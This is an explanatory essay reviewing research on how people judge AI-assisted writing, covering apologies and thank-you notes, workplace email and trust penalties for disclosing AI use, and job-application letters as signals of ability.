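The penalties for using AI in experiments on apologies and thank-you notes are much larger than the few percent that an AI label takes off a story's rating. People can enjoy a story without caring how much effort went into it, but they value an apology largely because it suggests that the sender regrets something and took some trouble to say so. They have less reason to believe either if a model wrote the words.

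### Four groups reading the same message

Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar of the University of Michigan ran two experiments, with about 1,300 US adults in total, on whether people suspect AI in everyday messages. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) reports the first, from November 2024, in which 647 participants each imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a close friend, a nanny's application, a cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. ChatGPT wrote all four.

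One group rated Alex straight after reading the email and was told nothing about its source, as is normal with emails. The other three groups first read a short description of AI chatbots and a statement about who wrote the email. The ratings covered ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and thoughtfulness. Zhu and Molnar put them on a scale where 0 is the average across all groups and each unit is one standard deviation of the ratings for a single trait.

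| What readers learned about the email | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote it without a chatbot | 0.39 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot could have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The human and AI groups differed by d = 1.69, about twice the usual threshold for a large effect. One reader in the AI group wrote, "I would find Alex to be lazy and insincere". But sending a chatbot's text unchanged is the most extreme kind of AI help, so this result is a poor guide to how people would treat someone who only used AI to reword a few sentences.

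Readers who learned nothing about the email's source gave Alex about the same rating as readers who knew that Alex wrote it. Merely raising the possibility of AI lowered the rating, so the first group probably hadn't been thinking about AI.

Zhu and Molnar also estimated how likely the unsure readers thought it was that a chatbot wrote the email. They assumed that these readers' rating was a weighted average of the ratings from the two groups that knew:

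implied chance of AI = (rating when unsure − rating when human) / (rating when AI − rating when human)

This gives about one in five. Yet 46% of the participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. These numbers aren't quite comparable, because "edit" includes fixing a comma, while the one in five refers to emails that a chatbot wrote completely. Readers may also have been more suspicious than the formula implies but given Alex the benefit of the doubt, since wrongly accusing a friend seems worse than being fooled by one.

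Zhu and Molnar ran their second experiment seven months later, with 654 people (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). The new messages included an online dating profile and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and the results were the same. Readers who knew that AI had been used believed that the sender had put in less time and thought, and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Perceived mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the whole penalty, but this explanation has the same weakness as the authenticity explanation in the fiction experiments.

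According to Molnar's summary for the University of Michigan, people who used AI at least every other day penalised known AI use slightly less than less frequent users did, but they were no more likely to suspect it when nobody mentioned it.

The main limitation is that Alex was not a real friend, so participants had no earlier messages to compare with the new one. A polished 230-word thank-you would probably raise suspicion if it came from someone whose texts are usually six words long. The participants' lack of suspicion therefore applies better to strangers, such as two people on a dating site, than to couples.

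### Thanks, apologies and blame from a friend

A reader who learns that AI helped with an apology might conclude that the sender is cold, or might only see the apology as weaker evidence that the sender is kind. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) tested unfriendly messages as well as friendly ones to find out which. In the main experiment, 280 people imagined working on a neighbourhood event with a friend called John. They read a text in which John apologised, thanked them, blamed them or bragged. About half also saw a note that "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Everyone rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

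| John's message | Warmth without the note | Warmth with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The small rises for blame and bragging could be due to chance. With about 35 readers per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest penalty for those messages, but probably not one as large as the penalty for the apology. A general dislike of AI therefore doesn't explain the results well, because John seemed less warm only when his message would otherwise have made him look kind. The note did lower ratings of his competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across the four messages, so AI help with an angry message can still hurt the sender's image.

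In a smaller experiment with 119 people, Khadpe and colleagues measured how much a message revealed about John. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write as he did, and how likely a cold person would be:

score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

A score of 0.5 means that the message doesn't help readers tell whether John is warm or cold. His apology scored 0.75 without the note and 0.50 with it, so the note removed essentially all of the apology's value as evidence. The score for blame moved from 0.39 to 0.50, though that change could be due to chance.

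Even so, readers of the AI-assisted apology in the main experiment rated John somewhat warmer than readers of the AI-assisted blame did. The experiment didn't test how readers would have rated him if he had sent nothing, which is the realistic alternative for some people who struggle to apologise.

Readers were fairly charitable about John's reasons for using AI. When Khadpe and colleagues asked why he had used it, about half of the 145 reasons people gave were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 were about not caring for the recipient.

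The British participants in the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* were harsher. In six preregistered studies with 3,935 people, Scott Claessens and two colleagues found that people reacted worst to AI use for love letters, apologies and wedding vows, and minded it far less for computer code and schedules. For personal messages, they saw AI users as lazier and less caring even when the users finished the work themselves, had good reasons and were honest about using AI.

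By contrast, at least one study, *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), found no evidence that an AI label harmed how people saw text messages. Most of its participants were university students in science and technology, who may mind AI less than most people, so it is weak evidence against the larger and broader studies.

### Earlier work on suggested replies and profiles

Before chatbots could write whole letters, researchers studied "smart replies", the short answers a messaging app suggests. Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual*, reports that people used more positive language with such a tool and saw each other more positively. But they judged a partner more negatively if they suspected the partner was using it. In a 2020 study that Khadpe and colleagues discuss, people held a sender less responsible for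 a conversation that went badly if they knew AI had helped. This fits the idea that people infer less about a sender, good or bad, from a message written with AI help.

Khadpe and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when they believed that AI had written the hosts' profiles. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, mentions a survey by the security company McAfee in which 31% of adults were using, or planned to use, AI in their dating profiles. Because that figure includes people who only planned to use AI, it probably overstates how many profiles AI had helped to write.

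### Whether an AI-written apology is worthless

Some people think that an AI-written apology is worthless even if the recipient never finds out. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An apology is valuable because it expresses the sender's own regret.
2. Words that the sender chose are evidence of that regret.
3. Words that the sender delegated are not.

According to an article from the University of Guelph, using AI signals that the relationship "wasn't worth the 20 minutes" of writing. But this can only hurt a recipient who knows about the AI. In the Prindle Institute's *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, the philosopher Weirich (2023) argues that writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation. If the same is true of apologies, someone who delegates the writing has skipped part of apologising, even if the recipient never finds out.

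The first premise is too narrow, because an apology does more than express regret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Apology*, philosophers increasingly agree that a genuine apology also acknowledges the wrong, accepts responsibility and declares an intention not to repeat it. "I backed into your car, it was my fault and I'll pay for the repair" is useful to a neighbour no matter who worded it. Even the philosopher Nick Smith's much stricter list of twelve conditions doesn't require people to choose their own words, though they must identify each harm they caused, which someone who only types "write an apology to my sister" may never do.

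The other two premises are about evidence. If they are true, the recipient can't tell from the wording whether the sender is sorry, but the sender may still be very sorry. Well-chosen words were never proof of regret, because a practised liar can choose them too.

Greeting cards are a good test of the third premise, because people like getting them even though somebody else wrote the verse. The printed words are poor evidence of the sender's feelings, but the sender at least thought of the recipient and picked the card. Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026), in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine’s Day could be disastrous*, asked people to imagine sending heartfelt messages. Participants felt guilty about passing off a chatbot's words as their own, but not about sending a card with a printed message. Givi and colleagues think this is because everyone knows the sender didn't write the card.

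Recipients must want more than honesty, though, because the British participants still gave lower ratings to people who admitted using AI. A printed "sorry" would also seem inadequate after a serious betrayal, so the premise has some merit when the wrong is bad enough.

In the same experiments, people felt just as guilty when they imagined a friend secretly writing the message, so the guilt isn't specific to machines. But people often ask a friend only whether a draft sounds like an excuse, and few people would call the resulting apology worthless. The sender can reject any suggestion that isn't true, whether it comes from a friend or a model. A friend does have some advantages, because she may know both people and can point out that the sender is apologising for the wrong thing.

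The third premise is least plausible when the sender writes poorly in the recipient's language. He might write a careful apology in Spanish and have a model translate it into English. The recipient would then read none of the words he chose, even though he decided everything the apology says. It seems clearly wrong to call such an apology worthless.

*AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context* (Glikson and Asscher, 2023) tested a similar case in three studies of a conflict at work. Using AI tools made the apology seem less genuine and made people less willing to forgive, and admitting the use didn't help. These effects didn't appear when the sender used only one of the three available tools. Zhu and Molnar describe this limited use as translation or grammar correction.

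This looks inconsistent with John's large penalty for AI help with only "parts" of his apology. The results probably differ because "parts" could mean almost everything, whereas Glikson and Asscher's participants knew that the sender had made limited use of the tools. If so, a specific statement about AI help may indeed bring a writer a smaller penalty than a vague one.

The argument therefore works only against apologies that the sender contributed very little to. If Maya asks a model to "write to Dana that the report is late", the apology in the email is no evidence that Maya regrets anything. Dana loses something even if she never finds out how the email was written, because it may lead her to expect more care next time, although Maya hasn't thought about what went wrong.

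### What the sender gains and risks

For someone who struggles to start writing, the main benefit of using a model may be that they send the apology at all. It is less clear how much a model improves the sender's image, because Zhu and Molnar's first experiment included no human-written emails.

Suppose that the help adds 0.2 to the rating on their scale when the recipient suspects nothing. If the recipient then learns that a chatbot wrote everything, the rating falls from 0.43 to −0.94, a loss of 1.37. The help therefore raises the rating on average only if the chance of discovery is below 0.2 / 1.37, or about 15%. The chance may be that low for one message to a stranger, but it grows over the many messages a couple exchanges. If each message has a 2% chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of 50 is discovered is about 64%.

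Senders may also feel guilty about using AI. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026) reports that people felt guiltier when the message was for someone they were close to, and less guilty if they never delivered it.

In a recent court case in Christchurch, New Zealand, a woman facing sentence for arson and other offences gave the court letters of apology. According to ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*, the judge asked two AI tools for a letter expressing remorse to a judge and concluded that hers were AI-generated with small changes. Her lawyer wanted 10% off the sentence for remorse, and the judge gave 5%. Otago Daily Times' *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters* gives his starting point as three years and nine months, so the difference comes to a little over two months in prison.

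He might have allowed only 5% anyway. He also said he didn't think poorly of her for using AI, because "not all of us are as good with words as others". Like the readers of John's apology, he seems to have treated the letters as weak evidence of remorse without holding the AI use against her.

In Katie Couric Media's article *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Molnar suggests that people who want to seem heartfelt should phone, leave a voicemail or speak in person. This is good advice for people who can do this. Someone who can't could write down what happened, what they regret and what they will do about it, then ask a model only to translate the message or fix its grammar.

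## Using AI to write at work

People expect a thank-you note to show some feeling, but a work email mostly has to convey information, so AI help should do more good and less harm at work than in personal messages. The evidence broadly supports this for routine emails. The case is weaker for writing that colleagues use to judge how hard or how well someone works, and several of the best-known experiments on AI use at work have little to do with writing.

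### Faster documents with better grades

Noy and Zhang reported the best-known early experiment in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. In early 2023, they gave 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails. The tasks took 20 to 30 minutes. Between the two tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it on the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the inconvenience of signing up for something. Professionals from the same occupations then graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had ChatGPT.

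On the second task, the group without ChatGPT took 27 minutes on average. The group with it took 11 minutes (40%) less and earned grades that were 18% higher (d = 0.45). These figures slightly understate the benefit, because a fifth of the ChatGPT group chose not to use it and some of the other group did use it.

Weaker writers gained the most. People with low grades on the first task gained one or two points with ChatGPT, while people with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's grades on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A good report from someone who may have used AI is therefore weaker evidence that they write well. This helps poor writers and slightly hurts good ones, because managers can't tell them apart as easily.

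Most participants added very little to ChatGPT's text. A third said they submitted it unedited. Those who said they edited it were active for only about three minutes after pasting it in, and the editing didn't raise their grades. But they weren't only trying to save time. When Noy and Zhang let some of them revise text they had already written without AI, 36% used ChatGPT to edit or replace it.

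The tasks suited ChatGPT because they required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Participants also earned a bonus for good grades, whereas office workers mostly hope for promotion. As Noy and Zhang point out, hoping for promotion may encourage people to show effort or develop a personal style, and ChatGPT helps with neither. On the other hand, they tested GPT-3.5, and current models write much better.

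Later research found that AI saved time in other fields too. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which law students with GPT-4 spent an average of 22% less time on tasks such as drafting a contract and a client memo. It also describes an experiment in which skilled creative workers could produce worse results when they let AI write most of the text, because they stuck too closely to its draft.

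### Email in real offices

Laboratory tasks leave out much of an office day, such as finding the emails that need an answer. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which puts a language model inside programs such as Outlook and Word. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft, could see how long people spent in each program but not what they wrote.

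Before the experiment, these workers spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Getting Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours on average. Many people hardly used it, so the researchers also estimated the saving for regular users, meaning people who used it in at least half of the weeks. Their method works roughly like this:

saving for regular users = average saving from getting Copilot / extra share of workers who became regular users

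The published estimates imply a share of about 36%. Dividing 1.29 hours by that share gives 3.6 hours, or 31% of the time spent on email. But this method assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved no time. They probably saved some, in which case 31% is too high. The 1.29-hour estimate doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is safer for a manager deciding whether to buy the tool.

Regular users answered about as many email threads as they would have without Copilot, and about as quickly, but spent 50 minutes less per week on email outside working hours. Some of that time was surely saved on reading, because Copilot can summarise long threads and pick out the emails that need a reply.

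Documents are better evidence about writing, but the results for them were weaker. Regular users finished documents they wrote with colleagues about 25% sooner, but showed no clear change on documents they wrote alone. Fewer than half of the workers used Word regularly, so the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. It still offers little support for a 40% time saving in ordinary office writing, at least with the tools of 2024.

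It is also unclear how much of the saved time benefits the worker. Dillon and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable effect of AI chatbots on earnings or working hours.

Clearer writing may also improve a worker's image less than one would hope. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026), 214 LinkedIn users rated one post by a person and three that a model had reworked, without being told about the AI. The researchers expected the reworked posts to seem more trustworthy, but found no detectable difference. Ratings rose most when they had told the model to add an idea that wasn't in the original post. This is a risky way to earn trust, since a colleague might ask the author about an idea she never had.

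### How colleagues see AI users

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments, with 4,439 participants in total, on how workers who use AI come across. Dolan (2025) also describes them in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using the AI tool expected managers and coworkers to find them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone what they had used.

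Their fears were justified. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than both other groups. The comparison with other help shows that people weren't simply looking down on anyone who needs help.

Reif and colleagues used 384 versions of the descriptions and found the same penalty whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. But *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) found that reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent for identical code if they believed AI had helped, and that the penalty was larger for women and older workers. These reviewers judged actual work, which may matter, but that doesn't obviously explain why the penalty would be larger for women.

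People can call a stranger lazy in a questionnaire without consequence, so Reif and colleagues also ran a hiring task with real money. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did, knowing that their own pay depended on how well their candidate had done. Managers who never used AI tended to choose the candidate who didn't use it either, while those who used it often were more likely to choose the daily user.

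The managers may just have favoured people like themselves. Nobody assigned them to use AI or avoid it, so the result doesn't show that taking up AI would make a sceptical manager more lenient.

These three experiments weren't specifically about writing, but the remaining one, with 1,006 people, included a writing task. Participants judged candidates for a manual task, such as handwriting notes, or a digital one, such as sending personalised emails. Some candidates regularly used AI, and others used tools such as Microsoft Office. Participants who didn't use AI were more likely to see the AI users as lazy and a poor fit, especially for the manual task. For the digital task, the penalty disappeared, and participants considered AI users a slightly better fit.

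The contrast is somewhat artificial, because AI is no use for handwriting notes. Still, this is the project's most direct result on writing with AI, and it is favourable. However, it reflects the opinion of someone who wants the emails sent. The people who receive 200 "personalised" emails might feel differently, and the experiment didn't measure their opinions.

Participants in all four experiments also knew almost nothing else about the people they judged. Reif told Dolan that the penalty might be weaker for people already known for working hard.

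### Trust after disclosure and exposure

In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann of the University of Arizona report 13 experiments on trust, which they define as willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the university's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

People placed less trust in workers who disclosed using AI, whatever the task. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. These losses are roughly three times the average penalty for AI-labeled stories, although the experiments used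 different measures.

Of these tasks, only the advertisements involve any writing. Schilke and Reimann also found that people trusted a job applicant less if the applicant admitted using AI for a cover letter. Students have good reason to care who graded their essays, because a grade is supposed to be the professor's own judgement. Few people care that much about who phrased an email about a meeting room, so I would not expect losses of 16% to 20% for such emails.

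Schilke and Reimann tried several ways of wording the disclosure, and none prevented the loss of trust. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work* reports that calling AI "just a tool" didn't help either. Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

It fell further when someone else revealed the AI use. This makes sense because the reader then learns both that the worker used AI and that they kept quiet about it. But the comparison leaves out workers whose AI use is never discovered, so it doesn't show that workers who say nothing do worse on average.

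### Laziness or impropriety

In *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, Reif, Larrick and Soll explain the penalty in terms of effort and ability. They say AI reduces how much of either a worker needs to get a good result, so observers can't tell how much credit the worker deserves and tend to assume it isn't much.

Schilke and Reimann explain the loss of trust in terms of legitimacy, meaning whether a practice seems proper in its setting. Students can feel that professors ought to grade essays themselves, even if a professor who grades with AI works very hard. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, their 2026 follow-up, suggests that AI use first seems unusual, which makes people doubt whether the worker is committed to the job and whether the work reflects the worker's own judgement, and that these doubts then reduce trust. The ratings in their experiment fit this order. But like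 the authenticity explanation for stories, this one rests on a mediation analysis, which can't establish that the doubts cause the loss of trust.

They also interviewed 130 people in writing about a human resources manager who shortlists job applicants with ChatGPT. Of these, 54 had no concerns, and the 76 who found it inappropriate then explained why under three headings. Under the heading about custom, they tended to write that using ChatGPT this way isn't normal. But the question had defined that heading as whether people see an activity as "common practice", so participants were partly repeating the definition.

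The two explanations overlap, since people judge commitment largely by effort, but they lead to different predictions. If people mind AI use because it is unusual, the penalty should shrink in workplaces where everyone uses AI, whereas it could last much longer if they mind the lack of effort.

The evidence on people who use AI themselves is mixed. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* says Reif and colleagues' work shows that the bias disappears among frequent users. Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty was smaller, but still present, among people who like technology or think AI is accurate, and Reimann says it persisted even among people who used AI often. The findings may differ because the teams asked about different things. A manager can be glad to hire someone who works quickly with AI and still trust that person's conclusions a little less.

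### How much of the email AI wrote

Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, of Macquarie University in Sydney, tested something closer to ordinary office writing in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026). They analysed answers from 547 people who had read a work email or social media post in favour of remote work from someone called JT. Participants then learned that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to "refine and present their thoughts", or that the tool had written it without JT's help or oversight. Finally, they rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

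| Who wrote the text | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

In the email, JT's rating was only 0.15 points lower with AI help than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With roughly 90 readers per version, the data are consistent with a drop of up to about 0.4 points, so a small penalty remains possible. When AI wrote the whole email, JT's rating was 1.42 points lower (d of about 1.1). Participants were nearly as willing to use the information in the AI-assisted email (5.46) as in the one JT wrote alone (5.55), but much less willing if AI had written everything (4.23).

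The same sort of help lowered JT's score by 0.79 points in the social media post. This may be because people want a post to be personal but mainly need a colleague's email to be clear. One participant wrote that "posts should be authentic and from the heart". The LinkedIn experiment showed no such drop when readers weren't told about the AI, which suggests that the label causes the drop.

The description of AI help favored JT by making clear that the thoughts were JT's own. A worker who says only "I used AI for this" might lose more trust. JT's email lost 3% of its trust rating with AI help and 26% when AI wrote everything. Schilke and Reimann found losses of 16% to 20%, which fall in between, as one would expect if people who hear only that someone used AI imagine something between polishing and full delegation. The comparison is loose because the tasks differed so much.

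Participants didn't predict their own reactions very well. On average, they said a note about AI would not make them view a text more negatively. They also considered such notes important, rating their importance at 5.40 on average on a scale from 1 to 7.

A newer experiment with a work email had a worse result for AI users. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the workplace software company Atlassian, describes a test of 961 US knowledge workers in March and April 2026. They all read the same email summarising a business proposal, and some also read that the sender had used AI. Those readers were 24 percentage points less likely than the others to recommend the sender for a high-visibility project. Atlassian also reports that they rated the sender "10x lazier", but a large ratio can come from a very low starting point.

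The two results are compatible. Sahebi and colleagues measured qualities such as honesty and reliability, and few people would call a colleague dishonest for using AI to polish an email. Atlassian asked who deserved an opportunity, which depends more on effort and ability. Its email also summarized a proposal, which shows how well the sender understood it.

How senders described their use of AI made some difference in Atlassian's experiment. Readers recommended 51% of senders who said AI helped them support the team and client, compared with 43% of those who said it saved them time. Both groups still did worse than senders who didn't mention AI.

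The laziness penalty almost disappeared among readers whose own teams celebrate AI use, who also rated AI users as more efficient. This fits the idea that people mind AI use less where it is normal. Atlassian concludes that culture is "the real fix", but it didn't assign people to teams at random. Teams that celebrate AI are more common in technology companies, whose staff may already have been more relaxed about it.

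### Workslop

Most of these experiments on the penalty keep the work the same or show none, so they measure reactions to a label or description. Colleagues can also object because the work is bad. "Workslop" is AI-made work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to check it, fill in what is missing or redo it.

Suppose Maya, the consultant with the late report, asks a model to summarize her survey and sends all six pages to her colleague Ben. The summary reads well but doesn't mention which regions sent their data late, so Ben has to go through the survey himself. If Maya saved 40 minutes and Ben lost an hour, their firm is 20 minutes worse off. Ben would be just as annoyed if Maya had written the six pages herself, but she probably wouldn't have bothered to write that much.

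Noy and Zhang's results don't rule this out. Their graders scored the texts but didn't have to use them, and the tasks didn't require precise facts. Most of their participants submitted AI text with little editing. That is fine for a generic press release but much riskier for a summary that Ben will base a decision on.

It is hard to measure how common workslop is. A survey can ask people how often they receive it, but they will miss AI work whose flaws they don't notice and count bad human work they wrongly blame on AI. A better test would give people documents from colleagues, some written with AI help, without saying which, and time how long they need to finish a task with them.

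*Inspired or entitled?*, a 2026 study, suggests that people respond both to a coworker's use of AI and to what the AI-assisted work achieves, and that their response depends on how much their own tasks are tied to the coworker's. Ben has more reason to care about the quality of Maya's summary than someone in another department who never needs it.

A reader who objects to AI-written text may be reacting to poor work or to the AI label. The problem is the work if they would object to the same text from a person who wrote it unaided, and probably the label if they liked the text until they learned that AI was involved.

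But even a reaction to a label can be reasonable, because the label may give readers information that the text doesn't. If Ben learns that nobody checked the summary, he should trust its figures less, however plausible they look. Similarly, the people who read that AI had written JT's email without oversight could fairly find JT less sincere, because the email gave JT's opinions and JT had played no part in writing it. Some of the disclosure penalty is therefore ordinary good judgement, and better wording is unlikely to remove that part.

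### Which work is worth doing with AI

Using AI for routine email probably helps a worker more than it hurts. Workers in the Microsoft experiment saved an average of over an hour a week, and the Macquarie experiment found no clear loss of trust when AI only refined the sender's own thoughts. The worker still needs to supply the facts and read the email before sending it, because readers reacted much worse when AI had done everything.

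AI is also well suited to standard documents such as press releases and short reports, especially for people who write badly. Strong writers mainly save time, and they lose some of the advantage that good writing used to give them.

The case for using AI is weakest for work that a manager will use to judge the writer. If Atlassian's 24 points are about right and there is a one in ten chance that the manager finds out, the expected loss is 2.4 points, or somewhat more if being found out is worse than disclosing. A clearly better proposal summary could easily make up for that. But if the worker has to disclose the AI use, the full 24 points are a lot to lose to save ten minutes, unless the team is used to AI.

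Some work messages are also personal, such as apologies and feedback on a colleague's project. Using AI to write these carries risks closer to those of using it to write to a friend.

Using AI to write may also harm workers in ways their colleagues don't see. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that people who copied and pasted AI responses found their work less meaningful. When they went back to writing without AI, their satisfaction with the results fell by 21%. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld, 2026) surveyed 403 people who write for a living. Those who treated AI more as a collaborator reported higher productivity and satisfaction, but also more long-term loss of skill. Seeing AI as a rival was associated with maintaining skills.

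A single survey can't show that working with AI caused the loss of skill, since people whose skills were already declining may rely on AI more. If working with AI does cause it, a junior analyst who is still learning what a good report contains has more to lose than a manager answering routine email.

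## Job applications written with AI

Unlike a proposal or a report, a cover letter has almost no use beyond what it reveals about its author, because employers read it mainly to decide whom to interview. AI help can therefore give one applicant an advantage while making everyone's letters less useful to employers, and the advantage may disappear once all applicants have the same help.

### A grammar tool for new jobseekers

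*Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports the largest experiment on writing help for jobseekers, which took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It involved 480,948 people joining an online labour market where profiles serve as résumés. A random half wrote their profiles with a tool that underlined mistakes, suggested corrections and commented on tone and style, but couldn't write a profile for them.

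The main results cover the 194,700 people whose profiles the platform approved. The tool raised the share who found work within a month from about 3.1% to about 3.3%, a relative increase of 8% (margin of error 3% to 13%). People with the tool didn't apply for more jobs or ask for different pay, so the difference must come from how employers reacted to their profiles. Among those who found hourly work, people with the tool earned 8.4% more per hour ($18.62 compared with $17.17), though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

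Van Inwegen and colleagues considered two explanations for why employers favour well-written résumés. On the "clarity view", good writing makes an applicant's skills easier to see. On the "signaling view", employers treat the writing itself as evidence of ability, so the tool would trick them into hiring weaker people and they would be disappointed later. But employers' private ratings of the people they hired averaged 8.84 out of 10 in both groups.

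The average rating is less reassuring than it seems, because only about 7% of the people who found work in the tool group did so because of the tool. If employers had rated those extra workers a full point lower, the group's average would have fallen by just 0.07 points, too little for the experiment to distinguish from chance. The ratings make it unlikely that the extra workers were terrible, but they could have been somewhat worse than the others.

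The experiment also couldn't show how many of the extra jobs came at the expense of other applicants, and it tested a tool that is now very dated. Van Inwegen and colleagues expected more capable tools to "ruin" writing as a signal.

### Why a letter can be evidence of ability

In economics, a signal is something people do partly because others will draw conclusions from it. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is easier to send for people who have the quality an employer wants.

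Suppose employers want simple websites. Rosa's work would be worth $200 to them and Carl's $160, but their profiles look the same. Either could write a letter that addresses the details of the job post. This would take Rosa $10 worth of time, because she understands the job at once, and Carl $50 worth, because he would have to look up half the terms. Suppose also that half of applicants are like Rosa, and that employers compete for workers, so they pay what they expect the work to be worth.

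If employers expect $200 worth of work from anyone who sends a tailored letter, writing one raises an applicant's pay by $40. Rosa gains a net $30 by writing one, but Carl would lose $10, so he sends a generic letter. Employers are right to expect less from him, so the letter works as a signal even if they don't care about the prose.

Now a tool writes tailored letters for free. If only Carl has it, and employers don't know, he gets $200. Once everyone has it, all the letters look alike, and employers offer each applicant the average of $180.

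| | Rosa | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of the work to an employer | $200 | $160 |
| Pay minus cost of letter, before the tool | $190 | $160 |
| Pay minus cost of letter, if only Carl has the tool | $190 | $200 |
| Pay minus cost of letter, once everyone has the tool | $180 | $180 |

Rosa ends up $10 worse off than before the tool, and Carl ends up $20 better off, half of what he gained as its only user. Neither would do better by refusing to use it. If Rosa writes her own letter, she gets the same $180 as everyone else but has spent $10 on writing. If Carl sends a generic letter, employers may think he wouldn't make even the small effort of using the tool.

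Employers still break even on average, but they now have a reason to look for other evidence. An employer who could identify Rosa and hire her for $180 would get $200 worth of work, so they could justify spending up to $20 on reading past reviews or setting a short test. Reviews won't help an equally good newcomer who doesn't have any yet.

The outcome is worse if good workers have better alternatives. Suppose Rosa can earn $185 elsewhere. She would take the job if it left her with $190, but not if it left her with $180. Employers then get only people like Carl, and once they realise this they pay $160. Carl no longer gains anything, and Rosa has lost a job that suited her.

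### Tailored letters on a freelancing platform

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this pattern on Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for small jobs by naming a price and writing a short letter. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers have little time to tell applicants apart. Galdin says they receive around 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*).

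To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each letter on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had clearly read the job post and understood its goal. Criteria about the particular job counted double, and a letter got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another one by the same person. The model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other. They measured effort as the time between opening a job post and applying.

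Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, writing a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job helped a freelancer as much as lowering their bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to favor tailored letters, because the same person wrote more tailored letters when they spent longer, and freelancers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating if hired. Freelancers spent only about a minute and a half on each application, but most applications fail, so the time adds up.

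In April 2023, the platform gave some paying members a button that writes a tailored letter. By spring and summer 2024, letters made with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for letters from before ChatGPT. The AI-written letters that took longer scored lower. Across all applications, tailoring no longer predicted who would finish with five stars, and its value to the applicant had fallen from $26 to $15.

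This before-and-after comparison can't isolate AI's effect on the signal, because other things changed too. Applications per job roughly doubled, and job posts became longer, perhaps because employers were also using AI.

### Strong and weak applicants

To separate the loss of the signal from these other changes, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if letters carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay falls by 5%. Workers as a group end up 4% worse off, even though they no longer spend time on letters. Employers end up about as well off as before, because lower prices make up for weaker work.

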